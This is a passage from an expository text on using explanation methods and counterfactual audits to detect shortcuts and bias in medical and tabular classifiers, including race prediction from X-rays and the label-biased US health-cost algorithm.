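Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations contain any information about a hidden shortcut, including information a person cannot see. They used a classifier instead of a human judge. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. The classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each, and they measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

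The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, dSprites first and 3dshapes second.

| Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80 / 100 | 89 / 68 | 72 / 60 |
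| Stripe | 83 / 100 | 88 / 87 | 71 / 72 |
| Noise | 72 / 99 | 80 / 70 | 74 / 57 |

The classifier succeeded even with heatmaps of images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. On 3dshapes, it identified the shortcut models from these heatmaps at least 98 per cent of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in them that would have alerted a person to the shortcut.

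They also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, a set of ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 for similarity to the truth, but a set of pure noise scored 0.965, which would pass for an excellent explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so these scores must depend heavily on the images and the details of the calculation. The classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret. It was 82 per cent with the ideal heatmaps and 51 per cent with the noise.

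The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles suggest otherwise. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which had the exact shortcut it was meant to detect, so in that sense the shortcut wasn't unknown. An auditor with one network could train a similar detector for hospital tags only if she had already thought of hospital tags, and then it would be much easier to paste a tag onto a few X-rays and see whether the predictions change. The study does show that heatmaps can contain more information than people get from them, at least for simple shapes, but it is hard to extract that information without knowing the shortcut in advance.

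### Horses, aeroplanes and black frames

Comparing many heatmaps at once can reveal patterns that nobody notices in a single one. The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its questioners.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP heatmaps to examine two image classifiers, a deep network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were accurate on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For pictures of horses, the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the Fisher vector classifier's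 "horse" score but hardly changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

They found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. To speed this up, they developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
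3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network and looks for sets with strong links inside and weak links outside.
4. Use the eigenvalues from this calculation to judge how many well-separated groups there are, and show those groups to a person.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy divided the horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. This was a good check of the method, although the researchers already knew about the tag.

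The aeroplanes are stronger evidence, because here an attribution method found a shortcut that nobody had planted or suspected in a deep network. The network accepted only square images, so a program filled in the missing edges, and in aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue. SpRAy showed that for some pictures the network was using these edges to recognise aeroplanes. People had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing how the program filled the edges strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in January 2026, offers tools for repeating the horse analysis and running similar ones.

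*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) also had some success, using Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights broad regions, to examine networks that detect melanoma. The heatmaps suggested that one network relied on the dark corners of some images. This is a success for SHAP itself, but the paper warns that its small dataset made such shortcuts more likely, and that nobody could inspect every heatmap for a large one. It suggests using heatmaps as a warning instead, so that doctors ignore a prediction when the highlighted region is clearly irrelevant.

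*Global explanations for discovering bias in data* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) reached a similar result. The researchers object that SpRAy considers which part of a picture a network relies on but not what that part shows, so they grouped pictures using both the heatmap and a compressed version of the picture itself. One of the four groups contained mostly pictures with black frames, which come from the doctor's magnifying instrument. Another contained mostly pale lesions, often with a ruler beside them.

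Grouping the pictures themselves could produce a group with black frames even if the network ignored the frames. Mikołajczyk and colleagues therefore added frames and rulers to 884 pictures and measured how much the predicted probability of cancer changed. For comparison, they also added red circles, which don't occur in the original data.

| Added to the picture | Average change, malignant lesions | Average change, benign lesions |
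|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 points | 32.0 points |
| Ruler | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Red circle | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |

The frame switched 197 predictions from benign to malignant. The ruler had no more effect on average than the meaningless circle, though it moved a few predictions by about 20 points. The frame and the ruler had looked equally suspicious in the groups, so an auditor who relied on the groups alone would have reported both as shortcuts.

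Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, applied several kinds of grouping to skin pictures, gut images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some of the artefacts were natural and others were planted. In the skin pictures, grouping the heatmaps revealed a planted black circle, which looks like the edge of a microscope's view and always sits in about the same place, but missed the rulers, which can lie anywhere. Grouping the pictures by which of the network's internal features mattered, instead of which pixels, revealed both.

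They also brightened some chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. SpRAy easily detected this shortcut, so explanations can sometimes find shortcuts that have no particular location in the image. Looking for unusual features inside the network, rather than unusual images, didn't show it clearly. An auditor who tried only one method might miss a shortcut that another would have found.

Finding the shortcuts was worthwhile. When the researchers added the black circle to skin images of every class, one network's accuracy fell from 87 to 28 per cent. After further training with a penalty for using the circle, its accuracy on these images rose to 76 per cent.

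A more serious limit is that grouping tends to find exceptions. If a network uses a shortcut for most pictures of a class, those pictures may look like the normal case. Pahde and colleagues ran into this with timestamps on gut images and noise in heart recordings, so they needed a method that describes all of a network's main strategies, not just the unusual ones. In a bias audit, a proxy that affects nearly every applicant may not stand out either. Experts also have to decide whether each group reflects a shortcut or a medically valid feature. Pahde and colleagues knew which artefacts they had planted, so their results don't show how often an expert without that knowledge would decide correctly.

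### Doctors, nurses and the degree of bias

Even when an explanation points to the right feature, an auditor needs to know how much harm that feature does. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested this by training networks to tell doctors from nurses. They varied the share of men among the doctors in the training pictures and reversed it for the nurses. For each network, they counted how many of 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one sex. They also used TCAV to compare each network's sensitivity to pictures of men and of women.

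| Men among doctors in training | Accuracy gap between men and women | Heatmaps that suggest bias | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 points | 19% | 44.0 points |
| 75% | 3.7 points | 20% | 37.5 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 16% | 6.5 points |
| 25% | 9.2 points | 18% | 32.5 points |
| 0% | 25.9 points | 19% | 34.5 points |

The accuracy gap varied more than tenfold across the networks, while the share of suspicious heatmaps stayed between 16 and 20 per cent. An auditor who found 16 per cent in the balanced network might well have called it biased. TCAV separated the balanced network from the others, but its gap was larger for the network with an accuracy gap of 3.7 points than for the one with an accuracy gap of 25.9 points.

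Tong and Kagal also tried a measure that compares how often the suspicious heatmaps came with wrong answers for men and for women. It followed the accuracy gap much better and ranked only the two most biased networks in the wrong order. But it requires the auditor to know each person's sex and occupation, and with that information she can calculate the accuracy gap directly.

The explanations could add bias of their own. The pictures that Tong and Kagal collected to define "man" and "woman" for TCAV showed mostly white people, so the scores partly measured race as well. A strong shortcut can also hide a weaker one that matters more to the audit. When Tong and Kagal trained a network on sports pictures skewed by both sex and shirt colour, most heatmaps highlighted the shirts, which made it hard to estimate the effect of sex.

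### A watermark in every heatmap

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that heatmaps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of what the network has learned, which may explain false alarms on clean models. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In one version, a pale watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third had no watermarks.

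The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues then produced heatmaps with five methods: Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation to SHAP for deep networks), Integrated Gradients, two forms of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method. They measured how much importance the watermarked area received compared with the whole picture.

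When a watermark was present, its area received roughly twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Without a watermark, the area received about the average. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 63 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark in training explained only 2 per cent. The other methods gave similar results. A simple edge-detection filter with no access to any network also highlighted the watermark.

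Storing the colours differently could even reverse the result. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about equally well, but Gradient SHAP now gave the area less importance when the watermark was there. This is probably because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the distance between the pixel's value and a reference value. If the reference is 0, the colour stored as 1 tends to be given more importance. The choice of background data for a loan applicant raises the same problem, which is easier to overlook in a picture.

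These results are a strong warning about heatmaps, but they don't show that every highlighted watermark was a mistake. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, and their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the version with more watermarks on dogs. The watermark was affecting their output, so a faithful explanation should highlight it. Networks that saw watermarks equally often on cats and dogs were hardly affected, but they may have learned to subtract the watermark from the picture behind it. In that case too, the score could correctly reflect what the network computes and still mislead an auditor who takes it as a sign of a shortcut.

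Clark and colleagues also removed the sign from every score. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" might differ from the others mainly in the sign of its scores, which their analysis would miss. They used one type of network with default settings and didn't test LIME or Kernel SHAP.

They suggest that the horse tag may have appeared in heatmaps because it stood out, and that researchers should re-examine similar successes. But salience can't be the whole explanation, because the tag was equally visible to both of Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifiers and only one produced heatmaps that highlighted it. The comparison is imperfect because LRP uses different rules for the two types of classifier. There is better evidence that the tag affected classification: an image of a Ferrari was classified as a horse after the researchers pasted the tag onto it.

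## Networks that read race from X-rays: a signal with no location

Watermarks, hospital tags and black frames each take up part of a picture, so a heatmap can highlight them. No part of an X-ray is known to show race, and radiologists generally believe they can't recognise it there. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained ordinary deep networks that recognised it very accurately (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). They then ran a long series of tests but couldn't isolate any feature that explained how the networks did it.

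### Nine collections of scans

The study, published in The Lancet Digital Health, used nine datasets: three of chest X-rays, three of chest CT scans, and one each of hand X-rays, neck X-rays and mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues used the race that patients reported, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients.

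| Images | AUC, same source as training | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for the networks' performance by predicting race from patients' records alone. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density and age together 0.61, and lists of diagnosed diseases at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. They also dimmed the brightest pixels to remove differences in bone density, and the networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of about 0.95.

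These tests show that no single recorded characteristic fully explains the networks' success. The claim in the paper's summary that their success is not due to proxies is too strong. A network trained on chest X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so some of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, but some could also be due to disease.

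### Filters, noise and black rectangles

Filters can separate an image into coarse shapes and fine texture. Networks trained on coarse shapes alone could predict race until the images were severely blurred. Networks trained on fine texture alone could still predict it when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than guessing. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

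*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes the search for a location in more detail. The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps for randomly chosen patients. Five radiologists examined the heatmaps and found no part of the body that was highlighted consistently. The researchers then covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and ran the network again. In the published version, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

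The networks could still predict race with the highlighted regions covered, but less well. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images and might disrupt the network wherever it lies. An auditor would want to compare the drop with the one caused by rectangles of the same size in random places.

The researchers also divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine parts and trained new networks on images with one part removed or only one part kept. With any one part removed, the AUC was still 0.90 or 0.91. With only one part kept, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for parts in the top row, but only 0.60 for the middle of the bottom row. This is good evidence against a simple shortcut such as a hospital tag in one corner. But each test used a newly trained network, so the results show which parts of an X-ray contain information about race, not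 which parts the original network used.

### Why a score for each patch can't name contrast

Suppose an X-ray is divided into nine parts that all have a certain texture, and a network outputs 0.9 if any visible part has that texture and 0 if none does. Hiding one part doesn't change the output, and SHAP divides the 0.9 equally, giving each part 0.1. SHAP would give the same nine scores for a network that responded to brightness in the same way. The flat heatmap correctly suggests that the signal isn't confined to one place, but it doesn't show what the signal is.

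Contrast is harder still, because it is a relationship between parts. Take an image with two patches, one with a brightness of 0.8 and the other 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network measures the contrast between them:

$$f = |x_1 - x_2| = 0.4$$

The table shows its output when SHAP fills hidden patches with black or with white, and the resulting scores.

| | Black fill | White fill |
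|---|---|---|
| Output, both patches hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Output, only the bright patch visible | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Output, only the dark patch visible | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output, both patches visible | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **SHAP score of the bright patch** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **SHAP score of the dark patch** | 0 | 0.4 |

With a black fill, the bright patch gets all the credit, and with a white fill, the dark patch does. Neither result indicates that the network compares the two patches. With a black fill, the patches would get the same scores if the network ignored the dark patch and returned half the brightness of the bright one.

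This problem may well arise with real X-rays. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the signal lies in the brightness of the pixels rather than in the structures they depict. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns, Zaiman and colleagues could identify race from the histogram alone, a count of how many pixels have each level of brightness.

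A network that used only the histogram of pixel brightness would give the same output if someone shuffled the pixels. If SHAP fills every hidden pixel with the same grey, any two pixels of equal brightness are interchangeable and must get equal scores. The heatmap is then the X-ray in different colours. Pale ribs might stand out, and an auditor could easily conclude that the network was examining bones.

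LIME fails on the sepia photograph for much the same reason, and heatmaps had similar trouble with planted blur. An auditor who suspects a particular diffuse signal can still test for it by altering that signal in the images, as Gichoya and colleagues did with their filters.

### Recognising race and using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained most of their networks to recognise race, whereas a hospital would buy one trained to detect disease. Banerjee and colleagues therefore took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze its internal features and trained only a new final layer to predict race. Its AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The features clearly encode race, since a new layer can predict it from them, but this doesn't show that the diagnoses depend on race. The published paper's remark that models "appear to make use of this capability" goes beyond its experiments, which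 did not test for new disparities in diagnosis.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between how strongly a network encodes a demographic attribute and how unequal its errors are across groups. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, attribute, training method and settings. For each network, they measured how well its features predicted the attribute and how much more often it missed disease in one group than in another. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger racial gaps in missed cases of fluid around the lungs, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.59 for sex and missed cases of collapsed lung, and 0.82 for age and X-rays wrongly labelled healthy.

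Yang and colleagues conclude that medical networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations support this but don't prove it, since some training settings could increase both the encoding and the gaps. Sutariya and Petersen describe contrary evidence from Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to diagnose disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Since the photograph network had never learned anything about disease, the encoding alone can't be a sign of a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues also found that differences in missed diagnoses between racial groups tended to disappear after they accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

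How strongly a network encodes race may depend on the kind of network. Glocker and colleagues found stronger racial differences in the features of a foundation model, a large model meant for reuse in many tasks, than in those of a network for a single disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one such model with radiologists. The model encoded more information about race than the radiologists could read from the X-rays, and its diagnoses had larger gaps between groups than theirs did.

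### Fair in one hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the suspected shortcuts. One method, adversarial training, penalises a network if a second model can predict the patient's group from the network's features. Another gives more weight to the group with the worst results. On new X-rays from the same source, such methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy.

The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer at the hospital that supplied their training X-rays tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in the two settings had only a weak positive relationship. A network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men,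 leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Removing demographic information still helped on average. When Yang and colleagues chose the networks whose features revealed least about patients' demographic groups, the gaps at other hospitals were smaller than when they chose the networks that had been fairest at the original hospital. Adversarial training also did better than the other training methods. But only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so the evidence from other hospitals is much narrower for race than for sex and age. In networks that label X-rays as healthy or not, smaller gaps between groups in missed diagnoses also came with larger gaps in how well the predicted probabilities matched reality.

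These findings required each patient's group and diagnosis, along with data from a second hospital. None of them came from heatmaps. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the study, advising hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough of it.

### Standing up or lying in bed

Some of the signal may come from how hospitals take X-rays. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google method that redraws an image while changing one visual property at a time. A program keeps the changes that most affect the classifier's output, and a panel of doctors, social scientists and other experts interprets them.

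In the altered images for a classifier that predicts race, one change was in the position of the collarbones. Their position also depends on the direction of the X-ray beam. Outpatients usually stand with the beam entering from behind, while patients in hospital beds are X-rayed from the front. The altered images gave the researchers the idea that the racial mix might differ between the two views, but they needed a count in the dataset to support it. The count showed a difference in the expected direction. Lang and Cole-Lewis don't claim to have found the cause, but they mention access to healthcare and the way the data were gathered as possible reasons.

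In a simpler example, the same method was applied to photographs of eyes, and thicker eyeliner lowered the haemoglobin level (a protein in blood) that a classifier predicted. Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a proxy for sex. A heatmap might have highlighted the eyelid, but a doctor could have thought the classifier was responding to pale skin there.

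*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) also traces part of the signal to technical settings, and reports that reducing their effect lowered the bias in missed diagnoses. The view, or the direction from which the X-ray is taken, could plausibly link race to diagnosis. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found that, among 112,104 chest X-rays, those taken from the front had higher odds of several common abnormalities, even after adjusting for other factors. If one racial group in a hospital's files more often had X-rays in bed, where they are usually taken from the front, a network could learn to treat the view as a sign of disease and make different errors for that group without using race itself.

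But the view is unlikely to explain everything. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race when all the training images came from one machine or one hospital. For heart ultrasound, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well at new institutions, but predicted race less accurately and with poor generalisation. The researchers attribute what success the networks had with race to known differences between the patient groups.

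Sutariya and Petersen tested whether processing the X-rays could weaken the racial signal. They trained networks to diagnose disease using only frontal X-rays, one per patient. They tried blacking out everything outside the lungs and a small margin, cropping each image to a box around the lungs, and evening out the local contrast. Then they froze the networks' features and trained a new layer to predict race.

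| Processing | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnosis AUC, Boston | Diagnosis AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The recommended cropping has a modest benefit. It made race slightly harder to predict at Stanford and had no such effect in Boston, where the networks were trained. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

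In the first row, without any special processing, the race AUC was only 0.64 in Boston, compared with the 0.80 to 0.86 that Banerjee and colleagues got from a diagnostic network trained on the same hospital's X-rays. The comparison isn't exact, because Sutariya and Petersen included Hispanic patients and balanced their test set by race and disease. They also selected the images carefully and randomly rotated and flipped them during training (augmentation). *Drop the shortcuts* reports that augmentation makes race harder to detect and improves fairness. Careful selection and handling of the training data may therefore weaken the race signal more than cropping does.

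### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP with Scott Lundberg, later helped lead an audit that used altered images instead of feature scores. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, argues that heatmaps are poorly suited to skin images because properties such as "multiple colours of pigment" overlap or spread across the whole picture. Nature Biomedical Engineering published the study in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

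They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from smartphone apps. The audit had four steps:

1. Train a generative model for each classifier on each of two image collections, ten models in all. Each model learns to redraw a picture realistically, changing only properties that push the classifier's output in the intended direction.
2. For each original picture, produce one version that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant.
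3. Discard pairs that fail to get the intended labels or contain visible flaws.
4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who don't know which version is which. Each independently judges which picture looks more like melanoma and records how the two differ.

Comparing two generated pictures, rather than a generated picture with the original, helps avoid mistaking the generator's artifacts for features the classifier uses. Repeating the process over thousands of images also shows how the classifier behaves in general, which a single heatmap can't.

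The dermatologists' descriptions covered what changed and where. The classifiers relied on some of the same signs as doctors, such as darker or uneven pigment in the lesion. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image. Colour balance can depend on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it may give the same patient a different answer if the photo is taken with a different phone. None of the five did well on a separate collection with diverse skin tones and rare diseases, though the audit can't show how much the background cues contributed.

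This method also has weaknesses, because a generator can change several properties together. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a different generator, with a separate control for each of seven signs that dermatologists look for. The control for pigmentation also changed a sign called a blue-whitish veil, and a second model measured a larger change in the veil than in the pigmentation. A classifier that responded to this control might therefore have been using either sign.

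Rahman and colleagues tested their audit on classifiers that were each trained to detect one known sign. The audit failed the first rule they had set, because the classifier meant to detect the veil had learned from images that differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. They then matched the training images on the other signs, and the audit identified the right sign for all 16 new classifiers, while TCAV did so for 11. In 21 melanoma classifiers trained on two datasets, increasing the pigmentation raised the melanoma score every time, which fits the earlier finding by DeGrave and colleagues.

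They also audited 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had no real signs of melanoma to learn. These classifiers also gave statistically significant responses, though the melanoma classifiers' response to pigmentation was about four times as large after adjusting for output scale. An auditor who uses generated images should therefore run the same test on a few classifiers trained on shuffled labels before treating a response as evidence.

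## A US health-cost algorithm: a faithful explanation of the wrong target

Labels that measure slightly the wrong thing are common and much harder to notice than shuffled labels. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that it underrated the needs of Black patients because its developer had trained it to predict what patients would cost, not how ill they would be. SHAP or LIME could have explained its predictions accurately without revealing this problem.

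### Equal scores, unequal health

The algorithm selected candidates for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

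The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with what happened to them in the year the algorithm was predicting. They asked whether Black and white patients with the same score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal health costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

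Both results can hold because Black patients generate lower costs than equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates their needs. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. They had less surgery in hospital and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

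To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the gap but does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swap used patients' actual illnesses in the following year, which could not be known in advance.

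The hospital's doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

To find all this, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the algorithm's scores, the patients' race, insurance claims to measure costs, and health records with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood-pressure readings. They also had to know what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) write in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the study used SHAP to trace the disparity to particular features, but Obermeyer and colleagues report no such analysis, and their evidence came from comparing the scores with patients' health.

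### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in their label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
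| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The programme was partly meant to save money, so cost was not an absurd choice. Whether a label is biased depends on which outcome matters, so someone has to decide that before an auditor can test for label bias.

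The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect label either, because somebody has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so fewer of those with diabetes may be diagnosed. A model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records had the same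 fault, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

### Two worlds with the same records

SHAP and LIME explain a trained model without using its labels or the patients' true need for care. The table shows the consequence in two invented worlds. Each has two groups of equal size, and the model's only input is last year's cost.

| | World A: group 1 | World A: group 2 | World B: group 1 | World B: group 2 |
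|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of care needed | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Last year's cost (input) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| This year's cost (label) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Model's prediction | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| SHAP score for last year's cost | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

In World A, the second group costs less because it needs less care. In World B, both groups need 10 units, but the second group gets only 7. The training files are identical, so the same training program with the same random choices produces the same model. The average prediction is 8.5, so SHAP explains a prediction of 7 with a score of −1.5 in both worlds. LIME's scores match too if it draws the same samples.

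If $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $Y^*$ the outcome that matters, the label bias for group $g$ is

$$b_g = E[\,Y - Y^* \mid g\,]$$

This is zero for both groups in World A, but −3 for the second group in World B. SHAP and LIME scores are calculated without $Y^*$, so no choice of background data, kernel width or value function can recover it. The −1.5 is a correct explanation in both worlds, but the model scores the second group too low only in World B.

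A complete copy of the training file wouldn't help the auditor, because the file is also the same in both worlds. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. Here, an independent measure of need would be enough to tell the worlds apart. If doctors examined a random sample from each group, they would find less illness in the second group than in the first in World A, and equal illness in World B.

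The example is deliberately extreme, because its only input contains no independent information about need. The real algorithm's inputs included diagnoses, so an auditor with the insurance claims and the patients' race might have noticed that Black patients cost 1,144 dollars a year less, even among patients with the same specific illnesses. But she would have found this by comparing the costs of equally ill patients, not by reading feature scores.

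### Planted errors in simulated loans

The SHAP project's guide, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, shows both a use of the method and this limit. It simulates 10,000 borrowers whose true risk of default doesn't depend on sex, adds errors to the data, and trains boosted trees to predict default. It then computes the difference between women's and men's average SHAP scores for each feature. These differences add up to the gap between the model's average outputs for women and men, so they show which features produce that gap.

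When the simulation under-reported women's incomes by up to $30,000, the model rated women as riskier, and SHAP correctly traced the gap to reported income. According to the guide, SHAP alone can't show whether women's incomes were misreported or really were lower. Misreporting calls for better measurement, while a real difference requires a decision about how to treat it.

Errors in the labels were harder to find. The guide next lowered women's recorded default rate from 40 to 30 per cent, as if lenders had failed to report some defaults. Neither the model's output nor the SHAP scores showed a significant difference between the sexes, because none of the four features was noticeably correlated with sex. After the guide added a shopping score that was correlated with sex, the model rated women as safer and SHAP attributed the gap to that score. An auditor might then have looked for an error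 in the shopping data, which had none.

SHAP did better than a simple comparison of outcomes when the guide combined the missing defaults with a second error, under-reported job histories for women. The two errors roughly cancelled out in the model's average output, but the SHAP scores revealed both.

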